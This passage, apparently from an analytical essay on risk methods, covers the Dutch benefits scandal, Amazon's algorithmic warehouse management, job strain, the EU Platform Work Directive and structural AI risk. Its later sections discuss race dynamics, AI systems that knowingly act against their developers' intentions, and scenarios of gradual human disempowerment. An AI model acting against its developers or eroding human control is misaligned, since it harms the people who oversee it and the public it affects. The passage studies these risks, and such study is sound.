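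STPA also covers false feedback. In July 2017 the tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The head of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that the tax authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The citizenship indicator stayed in use for about 15 months after the false answer. Requiring the regulator to inspect the model's scorecards itself, as it did in 2019, might have ended the indicator's use sooner.

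Missing feedback explains only part of the affair. The National Ombudsman called the treatment of parents disproportionately harsh in 2017, and four advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The information was available, but the people in charge did not act on it. An STPA diagram can show that a controller ignored a warning, but it takes a historian or a political scientist to explain why. Some feedback remained weak after the scandal. In NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024), Amnesty complains that supervisory bodies still have too little power and that people wait more than a year for an answer to a complaint about discrimination.

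None of these steps produces a probability, so STPA can't show whether fixing the benefits office matters more than preventing a pandemic. Using STPA to analyse both kinds of harm leaves open the question of a common severity scale.

### Trials on AI systems

Unsafe actions are easy to find in a scandal that several inquiries have already investigated. Shalaleh Rismani, an engineering researcher at McGill University, has run several studies that bear on whether analysts would find them in advance. Two of the studies also cover failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that goes through a system part by part or step by step. Analysts list the ways each step could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. They then multiply the three scores and deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

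An invented example shows how much the result depends on who does the scoring. Suppose the risk model can fail by flagging an honest family or by letting a fraudulent claim through.

| | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest family flagged, scored by a parent | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Honest family flagged, scored by an official who sees only paperwork | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
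| Fraudulent claim missed | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |

The parent's score puts the honest family first and the official's puts it last.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people from six companies whose work was to assess the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes and discussed it for about ten. Participants liked both methods' structure, and several valued that STPA starts from the people affected and what they could lose. But they doubted that companies would accommodate it. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people with no training in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of whether the methods work.

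*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) tried both methods on software that artists use to turn text into images. The study drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had built or evaluated such systems. It covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using the finished product. For the first stage, FMEA identified 22 possible failures, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups, so that the software would serve artists from those groups badly.

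STPA also revealed this problem and some that FMEA had missed. For example, the ethics team might send its requirements for the filters too late for the engineers to use them. No component would be broken, and inspecting the finished model would not reveal the cause. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, far less time than one of Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models took, but the analyses here were illustrations and not complete.

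The 2024 study applied only STPA to three systems: a warning system for blood poisoning in premature babies, an algorithm that doses insulin, and image generators for storyboards. The losses it considered ranged from a baby's death to a patient's loss of privacy or autonomy. In the hospital case, Rismani and colleagues point out that the model could pass an audit for accuracy and fairness and a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alert. The Dutch risk model could likewise have passed a fairness test and still exposed families to the repayment rule.

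These trials show that the methods, with little alteration, can produce plausible lists of social harms, but not that the lists are complete or that using them prevents harm. In the 2023 trial the researchers did the analyses themselves, and no second group analysed the same systems by ordinary brainstorming. They acknowledge that different analysts might get different results, and the 2024 paper suggests having several varied teams check one another's work.

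Khlaaf would go further and stop using FMEA to assess AI systems, because engineers designed it for defects in components. This criticism only partly applies to the 2023 trial, where FMEA was mainly a systematic way to ask what could go wrong and often found the same problems as STPA. It applies more strongly to the FMEA score, which can be mistaken for a measurement although it is the product of three subjective ratings.

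Khlaaf also warns about borrowed terms, which can make work sound more rigorous than it is. In computer security, "red teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers often use the phrase for searching a model for harmful outputs, which doesn't test an organisation's defences. Similarly, a tax authority could announce that it had completed a hazard analysis of its risk model after excluding the repayment rule from the analysis.

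Khlaaf includes bias in safety engineering. Her four-level severity scale puts discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm on the second-highest level, below death. Errors with serious consequences for many people are on the same level, which is probably where the Dutch affair belongs. The scale would then rank tens of thousands of ruined families below a single death, because it depends more on the kind of harm than on the number of people affected. Including bias on a common scale does not require everyone to agree on where it should rank.

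### Whether the analysis can question the policy

Analysts usually use hazard analysis to work out how a system can serve its purpose without causing harm. Rismani and colleagues admit that neither STPA nor FMEA can properly determine whether a technology is good for society. They give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which the methods might make slightly safer without settling whether anyone should automate this classification. By the same reasoning, a competent STPA of the Dutch system might have led to clearer letters and quicker appeals, but parents might still have had to repay everything for a forgotten signature.

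The strength of this objection depends on where the analysts draw the boundary. A team inside the tax authority can usually change only what the authority controls, so it would probably treat the law and the government's financial expectations as given. If parliament commissions the analysis, the repayment rule becomes one more action that may be unsafe, as in the table of controllers. The limit then depends more on who commissioned the analysis than on the method. Khlaaf's definition of safety also supports a wide boundary, because it includes harm that a system causes by doing exactly what its designers intended.

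Defenders of STPA can also reply that injustice may itself be a loss. Rismani and colleagues define a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, lists discriminatory service and political polarisation as losses alongside bodily injury. An analyst could therefore list "the state punishes an honest mistake as fraud" as a loss and trace how it might happen. The threat in Young's definition of structural injustice is much like a hazard, but Young counts the threat itself as a wrong, so the analyst would have to list exposure to it as a loss too.

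But the analyst has to judge what is unjust, because STPA provides no way to do so. In 2013 a minister might well have put "criminals keep public money" at the top of the list of losses. That loss and the injustice can both be listed, but some measures that reduce one will increase the other, and STPA has no rule for trading them off. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied a legal test of whether the use of nationality was in reasonable proportion to its aim, and found that it was not. A hazard analysis could have used that finding as an input.

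No engineering method proves that passenger deaths are bad, and aircraft engineers don't need one because everybody agrees that they are. Rismani and colleagues note that people agree a plane that could crash is unsafe, while many harms from AI are in dispute. The difficulty with structural harms is therefore that people disagree about what counts as a loss, though this can change. By 2021 the Dutch government had promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, officially recognising a loss it had been inflicting for years. The parents could have named that loss much earlier, which is a practical reason to involve the people a system affects when analysts draw up the list of losses.

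## Workers directed by software they cannot refuse

People agree that a torn shoulder is a loss, but they are less sure whether it is a loss to have to obey software at work with no way to question or refuse it. If this makes workers ill, epidemiologists can measure the effect much as they measure the effect of smoking. But having to obey the software may be wrong even when nobody falls ill, and then it is unclear what they should measure.

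### What the software decides

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Such software might offer a courier the next delivery, write a supermarket's rota, or count the seconds between a packer's scans. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) draws on a survey of over 6,000 middle managers in six countries about 15 uses of such software.

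| Firms using software for | At least one use | Instructing workers | Monitoring workers | Evaluating workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The survey used a broad definition, so these figures include a lot of ordinary office technology. A firm counts as a user even if its software only records working hours and involves no AI. Software with more serious consequences is rarer. Across the six countries, 14% of managers said their firm had a tool for punishing poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance.

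Most managers who used the software thought it improved their decisions, and workers may also gain if decisions become more consistent. But the OECD found that 28% of managers who used it saw unclear responsibility for wrong decisions as a problem, and 27% had concerns about how hard it was to follow the logic behind a decision. A worker who asks such a manager for a reason may not get one, as happened to the Dutch parents. Almost two-thirds of the firms say they consult workers, but the survey did not include workers.

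Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites more recent evidence about people who find work through apps. In a November 2026 report by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, over 40% of these platform workers reported intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and tasks turned into games. These are the jobs where software is most likely to direct workers, so the figure is a poor guide to work in general.

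Some employers also make AI tools compulsory. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. That August Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had missed a deadline to start using AI coding tools and had no good reason. These two cases do not show how common such requirements are.

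A compulsory tool can harm workers even when it works as intended. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (Gausen, Mitra and Lindley, 2024) studies AI systems that search a company's documents and answer employees' questions, and deliberately leaves out system failures. In one example, a system judges expertise by the number of documents someone has written on a subject. An engineer who spends the day helping colleagues would then look less expert than one who writes a lot of memos. The engineer who helps colleagues can ignore the system if using it is optional, but has to start writing memos if managers use it to decide who leads a project.

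The framework links such mechanisms to losses of workers' value, power or wellbeing. It is a hazard analysis built for structural harm and uses no probabilities. Its designers drew on research about workers' experiences but refined it in workshops with colleagues who develop and research technology, not with the employees who would have to use the systems.

### Speed and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

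Amazon has more than 740,000 workers in over 1,000 warehouses in the United States. The fullest public account of how it manages them is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), written by staff of Bernie Sanders, then chair of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Where workers have a computer at their station, Amazon measures how many tasks they complete per hour, the seconds between scans, and how long they are inactive. Some workers said they had to pick up to 450 items an hour from robotic shelves.

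Amazon may discipline the slowest 5% of people doing the same job in the same building, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal. No fixed speed protects a worker from a relative limit like this, because if everyone works 10% faster, 5% are still the slowest. Under documents from 2020, a worker must also be below half the expected rate to be disciplined, but the committee could not find out whether this condition still applies. Amazon says that dismissals are rare and that it asks only for what the vast majority of the team already achieves.

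Under the rules on inactive time, the software recorded 48 minutes for one worker in a morning. A manager checked the count and listened to the worker, who explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, but still gave a written warning for the other 34.

Employers in the United States have to record injuries that need more than first aid. The table shows the number per 100 full-time workers.

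| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

In its reply to the report, Amazon defends comparing its rate with that of large warehouses because the Amazon buildings in question have 1,400 employees on average. The committee prefers the average for warehouses of every size, which was 4.8 in 2023. Amazon's choice makes its rate look better, because it runs 168 of the 255 large warehouses and employs nearly 80% of their workers, so its own rate largely determines the average. Even so, Amazon's rate was higher than the large-warehouse average every year.

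Amazon also says that its injury rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. That is correct, but 2019 was an unusually bad year. Measured from 2017, the fall is about 10%. The company thinks that its faster deliveries over the same period refute the claim that speed causes injuries. However, it attributes the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers. If so, they are weak evidence of what happens to a packer who has to work faster.

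In 2020 an Amazon team working on what the company called Project Soteria analysed 42 possible influences on injuries, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slowness in March, when the pandemic began, so the team could see how injuries changed without that threat. It concluded that the pause had helped to reduce them. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The team asked to keep the pause, but senior managers refused because they worried about productivity and late deliveries.

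The managers then wanted to know how productive workers could be without more of them getting hurt. For one job, the team calculated that people could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 if Amazon also made several other changes, such as a large increase in unpaid time off. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan. The calculation is still recognisable as risk analysis, since it maximises output subject to a limit on injuries. Even if the estimates are accurate, they don't show that the employer is entitled to decide how much risk the workers should bear.

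A later trial at a warehouse in Washington state moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Injuries to muscles and joints fell by half. The picking rate dropped from 300 an hour to 260 at first, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The trial covered a single site for about three months, and the committee saw no sign that Amazon made the change permanent.

This evidence doesn't establish how many injuries the software causes. During the pandemic, orders, staffing and time off changed at the same time as discipline, and someone already in pain may slow down and get a warning before reporting the injury. Amazon says its economists found Project Soteria flawed. It also won a case in Washington state, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the authorities had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, a decision upheld on appeal. The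 committee's evidence is limited too, because the 135 workers it interviewed had chosen to come forward and Amazon handed over only 285 documents. The injury rates are reliable enough to show a problem, but they can't separate the effect of the software from that of heavy, repetitive work.

### Measuring lack of control

In the late 1970s, the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed that high demands at work damage health most when workers have little control. Demands include having too much to do and too little time. Control means having chances to learn and freedom to decide how to do the job. Karasek called the combination of high demands and low control job strain. A warehouse picker who follows instructions on a screen every few seconds is in this position, while a surgeon in a hurry has high demands but also high control.

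The best-known estimate of job strain's effect comes from *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012), which pooled 13 studies from seven European countries. The studies asked 197,473 people without heart disease about their jobs between 1985 and 2006, then followed them for an average of seven and a half years. About 15.3% had job strain, defined as above-median demands and below-median control within each study. During the follow-up, 2,358 participants had a first heart attack or died of coronary disease. After adjustment for age and sex, people with job strain were 23% more likely to have one of these events at any given time (hazard ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37).

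To estimate how much disease this represents, set the risk for everyone else at 1. If a proportion p of workers has job strain and their relative risk is RR, the average risk for all workers is 1 + p(RR − 1). The part due to job strain is p(RR − 1), so its share of all cases is

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)) = (0.153 × 0.23) / (1 + 0.153 × 0.23) = 0.034

This share, 3.4%, is the population attributable fraction, and it corresponds to about 80 of the 2,358 cases. In a country of 10 million workers with the same rate of disease, it would be about 540 heart attacks or coronary deaths a year. Those cases could be listed in the same table as the factory smoke and the laboratory outbreak. The same formula gives 36% for smoking in a large international study that Kivimäki and colleagues cite, so job strain would be a minor cause of heart disease even if the whole association were causal.

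The 3.4% is only meaningful as a number of preventable cases if job strain causes the extra disease. That requires several things to be true:

- People with job strain must not differ from the rest in some other way that affects the heart. Adjusting for social and economic position lowers the hazard ratio to 1.17, and cruder measures of position may leave some of the difference in place.
- Early heart disease must not be what makes a job feel harder. Kivimäki and colleagues tested this by dropping cases from the first three years, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.31, which counts in favour of a causal effect.
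- The answers to the questionnaire must describe the job and not just the mood or health of the person filling it in.
- The extra risk must go away when the strain does, at least eventually. Otherwise improving people's jobs would prevent fewer cases than the formula implies.

The third condition has become the main difficulty. *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and found a pooled relative risk of 1.14 for job strain. In the seven studies that estimated strain from a person's occupation instead of asking that person, it was 1.06, and the confidence interval included 1, meaning no effect. This method keeps a person's mood from affecting the estimate, but it treats everyone in an occupation as having much the same job. Pickers get the same score whether their managers are considerate or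 harsh, which could hide a real effect.

The fourth condition is also in doubt. *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease* (Rugulies, Framke and colleagues, 2020) followed 1.66 million Danish employees. In the year after people moved out of strained work, their risk of coronary heart disease was 20% higher than that of people who had never been in it, the same increase as for people who had just moved into it. Perhaps the damage takes longer than a year to fade, people were leaving because they already felt ill, or changing jobs is itself stressful.

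The next table applies these estimates to the same 10 million workers. Bonde and colleagues are reluctant to calculate such a share because they doubt that the effect is causal, so the last two rows only show how much the result depends on the choice of estimate.

| Estimate | Relative risk | Share of cases | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kivimäki and colleagues, adjusted for age and sex | 1.23 | 3.4% | 540 |
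| The same, also adjusted for social and economic position | 1.17 | 2.5% | 400 |
| Bonde and colleagues, all studies of job strain | 1.14 | 2.1% | 330 |
| Bonde and colleagues, strain estimated from occupation | 1.06 | 0.9% | 140 |

In the 2026 review, low control on its own had a relative risk of 1.10 and high demands had one of 1.03, so lack of control may matter more than being busy. Karasek proposed that the two are especially harmful in combination, but the three studies that tested this found no such effect. Bonde and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a causal link is limited and that any true effect is probably small. Nobody has completed a large workplace trial that could settle the matter.

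This is a familiar scientific dispute, and it shows that researchers can study lack of control with ordinary tools. The uncertainty range is 140 to 540 cases, much narrower than for most estimates of catastrophic risk. As with the hiring tool, researchers can also reduce the uncertainty by collecting more data.

The estimates don't yet cover algorithmic management, though, because the participants described their jobs in 2006 at the latest. No one has shown how many people the software has since pushed into strained work. The estimates also use the median as the cut-off for "low control", so if software took the same amount of control away from every worker in a study, the median would fall too and the number of people with "low control" would stay the same. A method that compares workers with one another can miss a change that affects all of them, as many structural harms do.

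### Power without injury

Suppose two warehouses have the same picking rate and the same number of injuries. In the first, management can change the rate overnight without giving a reason. In the second, management has agreed the rate with a union, and a worker who gets a warning can appeal to someone outside the company. The expected harm is the same, but many people would say the workers in the first warehouse have a complaint that the others don't.

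In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone else's choices, that is, without having to take account of that person's interests or opinions. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave still lives at the master's mercy and has to stay in favour. Interference that people can control and challenge does not count as domination. For Pettit, a strict rule in a warehouse where workers have that control could therefore leave them freer than a lenient rule in one where they do not.

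The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes employers as private governments in *Private Government* (2017). A government, in this sense, exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and it is private when those who take the orders have no say in how it runs. For example, Apple searched its shop workers' bags, which took up to half an hour of their unpaid time a day. Anderson argues that being free to resign does not make workers any less governed, just as the freedom to emigrate did not stop Mussolini from being a dictator. In the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that competition for workers restrains companies more than Anderson allows. How far it does so depends on whether there are other jobs nearby and on workers' general bargaining power.

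Algorithmic management can increase this kind of power even if no one uses it harshly. Unlike a foreman, who can watch only a few people at once, software can record every pause by every worker and keep the record until a manager wants it. Some Amazon workers told the Senate HELP Committee that they kept their own timers or notebooks in case a manager questioned a pause days later.

The disagreement about whether risk methods can capture domination is about probability. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue in Laborde and Maynor's *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008) that power reduces freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. On their view, a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. Most real masters are more likely to interfere, and their slaves give up many choices to avoid annoying them.

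If Carter and Kramer are right, an analyst could treat domination as a risk like any other, but would have to count more than the punishments. If 20 of 1,000 workers get a warning each month for going to the toilet, and another 300 put off going because they are afraid of one, the 300 have also lost something, and a survey could find them. If Pettit is right, a survey that counted everyone affected would still miss a wrong, because lowering the chance of a warning does not change who has the power to give it. Defining risk as the size and probability of a possible harm would then leave out part of what matters.

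Domination can still be investigated. An inspector could check whether workers know the rules in advance, whether they can get a reason for a decision, and whether someone independent can overturn it. The answers are mostly yes or no, so they suit hazard analysis or an audit better than a probability model.

### What the EU directive requires

EU law on app-based work follows this second approach. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. By the European Commission's figures, it concerns about 43 million people, including couriers, drivers, cleaners and translators.

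Its first part deals with employment status. Platforms usually treat their workers as self-employed, so they get no sick pay, paid holiday or minimum wage. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the law will presume someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, including through software, whatever the contract says. The platform then has to prove otherwise.

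The second part deals with algorithmic management. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* describe the main rights:

- Platforms have to explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers.
- Workers can contest significant decisions and have a human being review them, and software alone may not dismiss anyone.
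- Platforms have to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce such a system or change it substantially.
- Some uses of data are illegal, such as tracking people when they are off duty or predicting whether they will join a union.

None of these rights depends on how likely harm is. A courier who loses access to the app can demand a reason without first proving that the software is dangerous, which matters because platforms hold most of the data needed to prove this. In the Washington case, by contrast, the authorities had to prove that the pace of work was hazardous, and they failed after six weeks of testimony.

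The directive also requires platforms to assess the risk that their systems could cause accidents, strain injuries or psychological harm to their employees, and to take steps to prevent it. They must not use the systems to put undue pressure on workers. So the same law, and often the same labour inspectors, can deal with both injury and unchecked power, even though the two require different kinds of evidence.

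Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Some others already had relevant laws. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked it to do. The Commission can take late countries to court, which can fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistle-blower directive late. Most platform workers in the EU cannot yet rely on national laws that fully implement the new rights.

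The directive would probably not help Amazon's warehouse workers. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it covers services that organise individuals' work at a customer's request, whereas Amazon's retail customers are buying products. The OECD reports an active debate in Europe about further rules on algorithmic management, which could cover all kinds of workplaces.

Extending the same rights to warehouse workers might not change much. The worker with 48 minutes of inactive time knew the reason for the warning, and a manager had reviewed the case. But the worker had neither a reviewer independent of Amazon nor a say in the rule itself. Consultation provides neither, because an employer can listen to objections and go ahead anyway. German law already goes further where employees have elected a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology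 that monitors them, and an arbitration board decides if the two sides cannot agree.

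## Power imbalance, from rivalry between states to gradual loss of control

In the late 2010s, analysts usually sorted risks from AI into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining the circumstances and incentives that push people towards dangerous decisions. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped to turn a crisis into a war, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

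AI can change the circumstances in which states act. A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, and better sensors and data analysis could help a rival find them first. Suppose a country has ten submarines and its rival has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all ten becomes about 1 in 3. The country would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI.

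Circumstances also affect how people build and use AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that today's AI companies could complete every safety check and still drift towards failure. Its historical evidence is three technological disasters, so it cannot show how often organisations under the same pressure avoid disaster.

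A race between two AI companies, A and B, illustrates why replacing one reckless person may not help. In this invented example, each company can test a new system properly or release it early. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A releases early | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

A and B each gain by releasing early, whatever the other does, so each gets 3, though both would prefer 6. If A alone becomes more careful, it gets 1 and B still releases early. A fine of more than 2 for early release would make testing the better choice for both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend collective solutions of this kind, but point out that no legitimate authority could impose such a fine on rival states.

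The people whom an unsafe release would hurt have no moves or payoffs in this game. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolies, lost jobs and eroded privacy, but their main subject is pressure on decision-makers. They mention algorithmic bias only as an accident that a single company or country can deal with. The Dutch benefits affair fits only part of that description, because one country could have dealt with it but it was hardly an accident. Structural risk in this sense differs from structural harm, since a state may feel strong pressure to fire first without anyone having treated it unjustly.

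### Whether structure is a separate kind of risk

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) explain that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash involved both structural causes and some incompetence, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke later found this view too abstract, and wrote in a comment on the post that disasters come from bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture.

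*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests based on game theory, used the AI model GPT-5.1 to classify 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. The model labelled 604 of them (37.5%) as involving real strategic interaction between several parties. This share gives a rough idea of how often people write about such risks, but not of how likely or severe they are.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) rejects the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when people could see it coming, and that "misuse" suggests a villain. He thinks hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. In his view, most of the existential risk from AI is therefore structural, like climate change.

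Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to Shah as if nobody did anything wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents suggests developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes argued for keeping some way to separate disasters that an AI system's makers wanted from those they didn't, because newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are only about bad actors. But Byrnes agreed that the two categories leave gaps, since neither covers a war in which two countries' AI systems do what the generals want and everyone dies in the crossfire.

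Shah's point applies to structural harm too. McKeown's work on structural injustice describes powerful agents who could remedy an injustice but don't. The word "structural" may help them escape blame. Legal terms such as recklessness and negligence would often be more precise, because they describe what someone knew, or should have known, about the danger.

Google DeepMind still uses structure as a category. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines structural risks as harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. Sandy's case fits this definition, because even a helpful letting agent could not solve her problem. But the company's strategy concentrates on misuse and on AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, because structural risks often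 each need their own approach. This is a reason to use different tools and perhaps different institutions. A laboratory can change how it trains a model, but it has much less influence over how states compete.

### Maps, simulations and games

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, proposes tools for studying these pressures. He groups structural risks by where they start. Some start with a social structure, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested system, and others with an AI system, such as a social media algorithm that steers people towards extreme content. In a feedback loop, the social structure and the AI system make each other worse. Kilian also uses "structural risk" more broadly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, to include people's gradual loss of control over their own decisions.

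One tool is a causal loop diagram, which joins causes and effects with arrows. A plus sign means that more of one thing leads to more of the next, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. Here are two loops that could exist at the same time:

- Early releases make rivals afraid of falling behind (+), and their fear leads to more early releases (+). The loop has no minus sign, so it reinforces itself.
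- Early releases cause accidents (+), accidents lead to stricter rules (+), and stricter rules reduce early releases (−). The single minus sign makes this a balancing loop, which holds the process back.

The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger. Kilian suggests testing this with agent-based simulation, in which each simulated company or state follows simple rules, such as releasing early whenever a rival is ahead. An analyst can run the simulation thousands of times under different policies. The starting values could come from an index that scores countries on how fast AI is spreading, how far businesses and armed forces have adopted it, how good their policies are, and how dependent people have become on it. Kilian acknowledges that the index relies on rough proxies and doesn't measure any particular risk.

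He describes these tools without building them, so there are no results to judge. The index also has no heading for who gains power and who loses it. Two equally automated countries with similar policies could get the same score even if poor people in one have far less say than in the other.

Kilian also recommends war games, which people already use. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018 in which players make decisions about AI research and world politics. The paper draws on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Part of the game's purpose is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players may discover dangers because the designers put them there. Games are better for noticing possibilities than for estimating their probability, but that limitation matters less for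 structural harm. The method also isn't limited to generals and chief executives. A city council could ask its housing officials to play tenants with Sandy's savings and see how soon they run out of options.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Competing states and companies still need people to run them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) what would happen if that stopped being true. Krueger is one of the paper's authors. The argument goes roughly like this:

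1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human needs fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest. But they also can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
3. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply. Competition then pushes each company and state to use it, even if some of their leaders have doubts.
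4. As the need for people disappears, their deliberate means of control weaken too. A strike by people whose work no longer matters has little effect, and people without wages have little influence as customers.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI over people.
6. Eventually people can no longer influence the systems they depend on, and may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

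No AI system has to rebel or seize power at any step. Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless regard the outcome as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments such as those of Saudi Arabia and Venezuela have less reason to look after their citizens because their income comes from oil rather than their citizens' work. The paper exaggerates when it claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia may be the more instructive case because the state provides for its citizens while giving them very little political power. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was already a stable democracy when the oil was found. This gives some support to the paper's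 advice to tax AI early, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats being needed as a source of bargaining power. It uses John Nash's bargaining rule, under which two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. Two equally good bargainers dividing money split the total gain in half. The paper applies the rule to people and AI systems, while the invented example below applies it to ordinary people and the owners of AI.

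| | People do most of the work | AI does almost all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Total income with an agreement | 100 | 1,000 |
| Owners' income without one | 20 | 980 |
| People's income without one | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from agreeing | 70 | 10 |
| People receive | 45 | 15 |
| Owners receive | 55 | 985 |

Even if nobody becomes greedier, total income rises tenfold while people's income falls by two-thirds. If people refused to work, the owners would lose 64% of their income in the first case and about 0.5% in the second.

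The example assumes that people own no part of the AI and that the state doesn't tax it. If citizens held 30% of the shares, or received as much through a tax, they would get around 300 and be much richer than before. Critics of the argument often propose such arrangements. But citizens would then depend on the state to keep enforcing their claim after it no longer needed their work, and whether it would do so is the point in dispute.

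*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the process as a flowchart in which more capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who cannot afford the basics. This looks like one branch of the reactor's event tree, but no single event defines the disaster and many AI systems contribute to it. Much of the protection would therefore have to come late in the chain, from how society introduces AI and supports people who lose their income. The flowchart helps analysts find places to intervene, but they have no record of similar cases from which to estimate the probabilities.

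### Power seized by a small group

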